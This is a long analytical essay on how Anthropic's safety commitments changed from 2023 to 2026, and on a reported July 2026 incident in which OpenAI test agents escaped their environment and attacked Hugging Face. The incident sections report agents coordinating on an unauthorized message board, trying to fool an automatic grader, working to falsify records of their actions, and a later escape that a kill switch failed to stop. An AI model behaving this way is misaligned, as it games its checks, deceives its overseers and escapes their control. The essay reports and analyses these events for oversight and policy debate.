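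Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier did more to recruit safety-minded staff than the company's formal safety policy did. So Anthropic benefited from the impression that it would not push the frontier, even though nobody has produced a written promise.

By May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company as addressing risks "as we push the boundaries of AI capability". A year later Mowshowitz considered its models clearly at the frontier. He complains that Anthropic knew people were making career decisions based on the earlier impression of the company and did nothing to correct it.

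The restraint was always going to be hard to keep. A company that studies near-frontier models has to build them, and it pays for them by selling a product that customers could also buy from a rival. If it stays a step behind, it risks losing those customers and the revenue it needs to stay near the frontier.

### The first version of the promise

In September 2023 Anthropic made a much more definite promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it based on a framework from Paul Christiano and the evaluators who later became METR (Anthropic, 2023). Under this if-then commitment, Anthropic must pause if a model reaches a dangerous capability before the required safeguards are in place.

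The policy concerned catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for dangerous germs. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic put its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it could complete at least half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

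Anthropic then could not train an ASL-3 model until its security was good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model and to make theft expensive even for a state. It could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get help causing a catastrophe from it.

A model keeps improving between tests, so Anthropic planned a safety margin. It measured growth in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in method. It would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to design tests that gave a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. Call the danger point *D*. A model that only just avoids the warning is slightly below *D*/6, and by the next test it has grown to at most

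4 × *D*/6 = 2*D*/3

so Anthropic would catch it before it became dangerous. The arithmetic is sound, but it requires some idea of where *D* is. A year later Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict it with confidence.

Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that the danger of other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk, so it could not use competitors as an excuse to break the rule. It said this was to avoid a race to the bottom. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

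Anthropic presented its responsible scaling policy (RSP) as a serious constraint. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger promoted such policies as a concrete alternative to vague calls for a halt. When a critic objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the critic evidently hadn't read it.

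### Amendments before the rewrite

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but made many of the details more flexible. Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold of dangerous capability. It dropped the sixfold margin as a requirement and raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself now triggered further testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research.

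Some of these changes followed from small failures to comply, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right. But it responded to the late tests partly by giving itself more time, which an organization can always do when it writes, applies and amends its own rules.

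The most important change in version 2.0 was in a footnote. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, because Anthropic would then be adding only a little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Thirteen months earlier, in 2023, Anthropic had said that other companies' dangerous models were no excuse for weaker safeguards. It did not mention the new exception in its published list of the most notable changes.

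Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split the threshold for AI research in two. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, so that protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to trick a model into giving it than to steal the model.

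That may be true, but the timing looked bad. Later that month Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum the day the news came out.

The policy also made Anthropic do things it probably would not have done otherwise. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, largely because the RSP required models to resist misuse. The work required cooperation from teams across the company, including people who dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had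 blocked. Anthropic activated these protections because it could no longer show that Opus 4 was safe, although it had no proof that the model was dangerous.

### Clause by clause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the old promises moved into the second category.

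| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are missing | Use equally strong interim measures, or else pause training or withdraw the model | No general duty to pause |
| Competitors are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if one reaches, or is about to reach, a threshold without equivalent ones | Most stronger safeguards depend on competitors from the start |
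| Models that help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of the most capable models by states | Anthropic must protect against it | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that does AI research | Two thresholds, starting with the work of an entry-level researcher, and a duty to show that risks are acceptable | One much higher threshold, and the safety argument is a recommendation to the industry |
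| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Public reporting | Summaries of assessments when it releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
| Outside checks | Yearly review of whether it followed its procedures | The same, plus review of some risk reports |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In both, it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In the first, Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it can resume if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model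 can make that argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if three companies are within a few months of each other and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot say that all its competitors are careful. Its founders worried most about this kind of race. Version 3.0 also shifts the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show that the model was below a threshold. Now it has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors' secret work. Karnofsky thinks these clauses have little upside or downside as written, and describes them as a way to signal intentions.

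Two new documents are meant to make up for the promises Anthropic dropped. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. For example, Anthropic aims to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable. It grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

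In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to estimate the danger that remains after its precautions and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the reports. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other companies are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, must also approve.

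Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. They can publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. Karnofsky would have liked a lower threshold for requiring review but says impartial reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the reports. METR refuses such donations, which removes part of the problem.

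Anthropic revised the policy several more times in the following months. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought best, and that its threshold for AI research meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. By then Anthropic had also met two of its roadmap goals, one of which was to launch some ambitious security projects. Launching a project is a low bar, so that goal needed replacing, and Anthropic set more detailed ones in its place.

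Version 3.2, later in April, let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This strengthened a check that the February version had left mostly to management. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. If one developer stops to build better safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

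When Anthropic announced the new version, it also explained what it had expected in 2023 and what had happened since (Anthropic, 2026). It had hoped that thresholds would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

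The higher safety levels also looked impossible for one company to reach. The research organization RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect models against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He estimated that meeting the old requirements on that schedule could have meant pausing for years.

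Karnofsky also argues that the promise to pause made it harder to judge the models honestly. Anthropic itself decided whether its models had crossed a threshold, and deciding that one had could have stopped its business. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

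This is the best of the arguments, because it identifies a fault in the rule that would exist even if every competitor were careful. But Anthropic could also have removed the pressure by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the line, although suitable outside judges may not have existed, as Karnofsky says of reviewers. Instead, it kept the decision and removed most of the penalty that gave the rule its force.

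The argument from competition is harder to test, because any developer can use it. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 10. If one stops, the total falls to about 8, so each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger. If all five reason this way, nobody stops. Anthropic meant the 2023 footnote to block this reasoning. Version 3.0 allows it but requires Anthropic to publish the comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

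It is also uncertain whether a pause would change anyone else's behaviour. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organization GovAI think it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky expects that in today's politics it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. If so, Anthropic's strong position makes it unusually well placed to propose one, and its critics can fairly ask how hard it has tried. Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause, and has written a private document about when he would favour one.

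### Could Anthropic have known?

Some parts of the 2023 plan worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies besides Anthropic had one by 2026. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. The RSP was not the only cause, since METR was promoting the idea to the whole industry. Still, the spread of these frameworks is evidence for a race to the top in measures that require little sacrifice, though there has been no comparable race to adopt a binding pause.

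The people who designed the policy had foreseen several of the problems. In September 2023, METR's introduction to such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, suggested an escape clause in case reckless developers rushed ahead. Karnofsky also thought at the time that protecting models from states was unachievable if powerful AI came soon. He assumed that companies would push back against impossible requirements, or that people would eventually "figure something out". Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 of the policy that testing for dangerous abilities was fundamentally difficult. The size of the grey area between provably safe and provably dangerous was harder to predict, and Karnofsky admits he underestimated it.

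Habryka and others argued in 2023 for limiting the computing power that companies could use, instead of waiting for tests to show danger. Habryka says political support for slowing AI down is now about what he expected. Karnofsky replies that he has seen even less support for direct limits than for conditional rules, so the weakness of conditional rules does not show that direct limits would have succeeded. He also writes that poor prospects for regulation were already familiar by 2026 and did not prompt the rewrite, which makes it harder to present the rewrite as a response to new evidence.

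Karnofsky says he did not expect people to treat the policy as a hard, unilateral commitment. But Anthropic itself had used the words "unilaterally" and "commitment to pause." He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression.

Anthropic's old escape clause allowed lower safeguards once a competitor had passed a threshold without adequate protection, or was about to. In version 3.0 Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule early because it expected the condition to be met. Karnofsky argues that a last-minute change would have sent a worse signal, and that the old requirements were distorting daily work. Both are reasonable grounds for rewriting the condition, but Anthropic still did not follow the one it had set in advance.

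Karnofsky, the main author of the rewrite, had pushed for it since February 2025 and stood to lose a great deal from a pause. He disclosed in *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post supporting such policies, that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, and he has explained them in more detail than the company did.

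### A better policy or a broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more information. They prefer the third option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they point out that it did not weaken any existing safeguard. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer publishes its reasons for going ahead in such a structured way.

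They still have substantial reservations. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the added openness. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board to approve releases above a certain capability. They write that, for now, Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". They also think a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it.

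Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but he objects that it had already benefited from making it. He quotes Habryka, who wrote in the LessWrong discussion that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Habryka added that employees had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Such assurances helped the company answer critics and recruit people who might otherwise have stayed away. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wants people to hold the company responsible for breaking a promise.

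Anthropic's employees disagree about how much they had promised. Hubinger says he claimed only that the policy made its conditions clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. He also says his case for such policies always depended on governments turning them into law. Thomas thinks the new version is better but admits that he and many colleagues made the early commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, which he calls poor judgment. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. But a promise is useful mainly because it still holds after the person who made it changes their mind about the merits.

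Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions and stop using the word "committed". He expects it to treat other companies' behaviour as an excuse for going ahead in almost any circumstances, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever undertakes a long and costly pause. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that without a fixed threshold to trigger an alarm, danger could rise gradually and nobody would notice when to stop.

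### The dispute with the Defense Department

While Anthropic was loosening its promises about its own models, it kept its restrictions on how the US Defense Department could use Claude. The department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded in early 2026 the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

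On 27 February, three days after the new RSP came out, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. In April, its competitor Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon on terms like those Anthropic had rejected.

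Karnofsky had been working on the RSP rewrite for a year, so the department's threats can't have been its origin. The rewrite also didn't give the department what it wanted, because the restrictions on surveillance and weapons were not part of the RSP. Some coverage still connected the two events. For example, the full headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* placed the rewrite "amid threats" from the department.

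The dispute is good evidence against the simplest account of drift, in which Anthropic gives up any principle that costs it money. Anthropic risked a large contract, its other government business and the hostility of the president, all of which it could have avoided by signing. But the restrictions limited what a customer could do with Claude, and Anthropic could keep them while still building better models. A pause would mean giving up the position at the frontier on which its theory depends, so its firmness towards the Pentagon is weak evidence of whether it would pause. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for the stand, and says he has more hope for a company that takes one now than for a company that promises to take one later.

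## The second half of 2026, when developers named their own work as the danger

Anthropic gave up its general duty to pause in February 2026, partly because less careful competitors would keep going if it paused. Five months later its competitor OpenAI lost control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that agents it was testing had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of November OpenAI had paused some of its training, Anthropic had postponed its next model, and California had sued OpenAI.

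### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered the attack the first real-world case of AI escaping its developer's control, which researchers had feared for years. The immediate damage was limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

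OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had seen signs of agents leaving their test environments as early as May.

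OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. A stronger test environment would address a security problem, but fixing misalignment also requires OpenAI to change how it trains its models.

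OpenAI used the model mainly responsible only for internal research. The safety committee of OpenAI's charity can halt a release, but OpenAI was not releasing this model. Many of the safeguards that developers had built since 2023 focused on public release, and this model caused damage before any release.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

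In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had assumed a few agents got out separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Cotra had also assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but most that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer that would grade them, so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others learn something useful. The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions, though she did not see them succeed in altering past records.

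These findings matter because developers' plans often assume that they can study a dangerous model inside the laboratory and then decide what to do with it. Cotra told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments was a "losing battle", because agents would be much more capable in six months and would look for new weaknesses if their training still gave them the same motives. On this view, better containment gives developers time, which they have to use to stop training models that will do almost anything for a high score.

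The investigation had serious limits. Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think that agent deceived them but cannot confirm this. They looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, although the warning signs went back to May. Cotra's impression that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover is a personal judgment that can't be checked against any agreed scale. The evidence that the agents cooperated to cheat is much firmer, because they left thousands of written messages about it.

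OpenAI was not the only developer with this problem. In May, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or concealing what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied internal models and information for the report. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also reported cases in which its agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks.

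METR wants companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so the six days at OpenAI were too short for one.

### How OpenAI responded

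On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Eight days later the company published its technical account alongside METR's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses several factors behind the attack, including difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way out.

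Despite the overhaul, there was another escape on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use in which a model could operate tools. OpenAI had also concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, which is close to what Cotra had said in August.

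OpenAI's pauses are relevant to the argument Anthropic made in February. Karnofsky had expected a company that paused alone to fall behind its rivals. OpenAI paused some of its most important work and remained one of Anthropic's main rivals. However, it had just had a public accident. Investors can understand a company that pauses to repair something, but they may be less patient with one that pauses because it expects an accident.

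### Amodei changes the threat model

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Within days Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He wrote that two developments had convinced him.

One was the speed of progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*, and he feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

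The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a group of more capable agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's founders had argued that a careful company at the frontier would make the race safer, which assumes that carelessness is mostly a problem at other companies. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, although it happened at the company Anthropic's founders had left and would have fit that argument easily. He pointed to similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and wanted every frontier developer to "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the attack).

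Amodei roughly followed the recommendation in the Northgate example when he compared his own company with its expected adversary. But he still treated authoritarian states as an adversary too. He argued that they must not build powerful AI first, and he wanted a slowdown that would preserve the American lead.

He called his remedy *pacing*, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. He proposed three steps:

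1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and alone. The second step needs help from governments because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law, for instance, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

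In an earlier essay Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he said the calls for a pause in 2023 had also made little sense to him, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of the day could not deceive, cheat or attack computers in any significant way, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

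This is a better reason for changing course than most that developers have given, because the evidence concerns the danger itself. Unlike OpenAI's discovery in 2017 that computing was expensive, the behaviour of 1,200 agents is evidence of whether leading laboratories can control what they build.

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were late, and it would have used the time to finish them. Amodei's account of that year is compatible with the promise, because he is discussing alignment research and the promise also covered security and misuse. The two still fit awkwardly, since people who joined Anthropic because of the promise would not have guessed that its chief executive saw little use for a pause.

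### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic moved quickly on the first step. On 18 September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, and on 15 October it announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools.

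The case for evaluators working inside the company follows from the July incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to examine a model shortly before its release. Tests at that stage could not have caught agents that misbehaved much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models, and an outsider who sees only the finished model cannot judge whether the company's monitoring works. The argument is sound, although Apollo stood to gain if developers accepted it, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

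Giving evaluators access is easier than making them independent. Anthropic's criteria call for evaluators to be financially independent of the company they evaluate and exclude those who own shares in it. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. If any of Anthropic's money pays Accenture's evaluators, they will depend financially on the company they are evaluating. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

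METR takes no money from AI companies, so it avoids that problem. But Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings before publication, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is reasonable to remove real secrets, since some of what METR learns could help criminals. Readers, though, cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 raised the same difficulty.

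### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's more expensive steps became known on 30 November, less than two weeks after its initial public offering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described them as first steps towards following the rules he wanted Congress to pass.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if the January results were not good enough. No incident had prompted the delay. Constantin also reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until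 it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches.

It was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the previous months. Jan Leike had complained of the reverse at OpenAI in 2024.

Finally, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. The wait is an experiment, and Anthropic may extend it. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, giving researchers time to study a new model before that model helps build its successor.

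Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. Anthropic will effectively lose less than six weeks, because smaller experiments continue and will recover some of the time, though "far from all" of it, according to his footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). He also estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead, so Anthropic can delay without giving up the race with China, which is the one he most wants to win.

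The delay is much shorter than the time he thinks is necessary. In September he wanted an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of that. The 14-day wait is a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

| | What Anthropic had done by 30 November | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | METR and others at Anthropic, on terms Anthropic agreed with them | Employee-like access at frontier developers |
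| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | A delay of at least six weeks, which Anthropic can end when it is satisfied | Government power to block training or use of a model if safety has not kept up |

### February's argument, nine months later

Amodei kept February's argument against pausing alone. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and wrote that Anthropic's theory of how to make AI safer remained the same. Both versions depend on governments binding everyone at once.

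Anthropic changed its approach by slowing down before its competitors had agreed to. By November, it had made at least one unilateral commitment, on evaluators, and accepted a delay whose cost it called very substantial.

The two positions are easier to reconcile with some invented figures, which start from an example by Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose things go well with 80 per cent probability if Anthropic builds the decisive system and 60 per cent if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a chance *w* of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

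0.8*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6 + 0.2*w*

With *w* at one third, the overall chance is about 67 per cent, and it drops to 60 per cent if Anthropic stops for good. If a six-week delay lowers *w* only from 33 to 30 per cent, the overall chance falls by less than one percentage point. The delay is then worthwhile if it raises the 80 per cent figure by a little over 2 points. Someone who accepts February's argument against stopping can therefore favour a short delay without contradiction.

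The same calculation depends on an assumption that critics dispute, that Anthropic's presence in the race does not make the race more dangerous. If competing with Anthropic hurries everyone and lowers both probabilities by 7 points, Anthropic's participation does slightly more harm than good. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is pulling its rivals into both races at once, which is a bad trade-off if the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can encourage better practices from second place.

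The November delay was also a judgment by Anthropic's leaders, not something its written rules required. A few weeks earlier, the company had announced that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Even if this is the threshold in the February policy, that policy does not require a delay when rivals are close behind and one of them is careless. The same leaders can end the delay in January if they decide it has lasted long enough.

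Outsiders therefore have few promises to rely on and must judge mostly by actions. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what finding would persuade him. The actions are still strong evidence, because an organization that responds only to evidence in favour of growth would not have postponed its next product.

### Musk, Altman, Google DeepMind and the White House

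Other industry leaders praised the September essay. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing development. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of a model called Astra to strengthen its safeguards.

Unlike Musk's post, OpenAI's delays required it to give something up. Dearnaley argues that OpenAI had already been forced to slow down that autumn by about as much as Anthropic. If he is right, Anthropic lost little ground to its main American rival, so its delay was less of a sacrifice. But this also suggests that two competitors can slow down in the same season without a formal agreement.

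On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. The next day, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company can profit from this process and still want limits on it, as Anthropic does. But Amodei's second step depends on all the leading developers, and the process he presents as a danger also improves their products.

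The US government had meanwhile produced the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic signed the accord, in which companies pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and Amodei welcomed it as support for steps like his own. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, is looser than employee-like access, because a company could partner with an evaluator and show it very little. Amodei also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest start on his third step.

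### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei should not decide how fast AI develops. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine and agrees that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. He also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

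Karpf is especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will end up more like Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor before the energy company collapsed. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that competitive pay would probably come from people with a stake in the company. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

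The point about authority is correct, and resource dependence theory would predict trouble from it. METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay. It also competes with AI companies for staff, so its employees face a real temptation to join them. Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen fits METR less well, since donors pay its salaries and its report on OpenAI contained much that OpenAI would have disliked.

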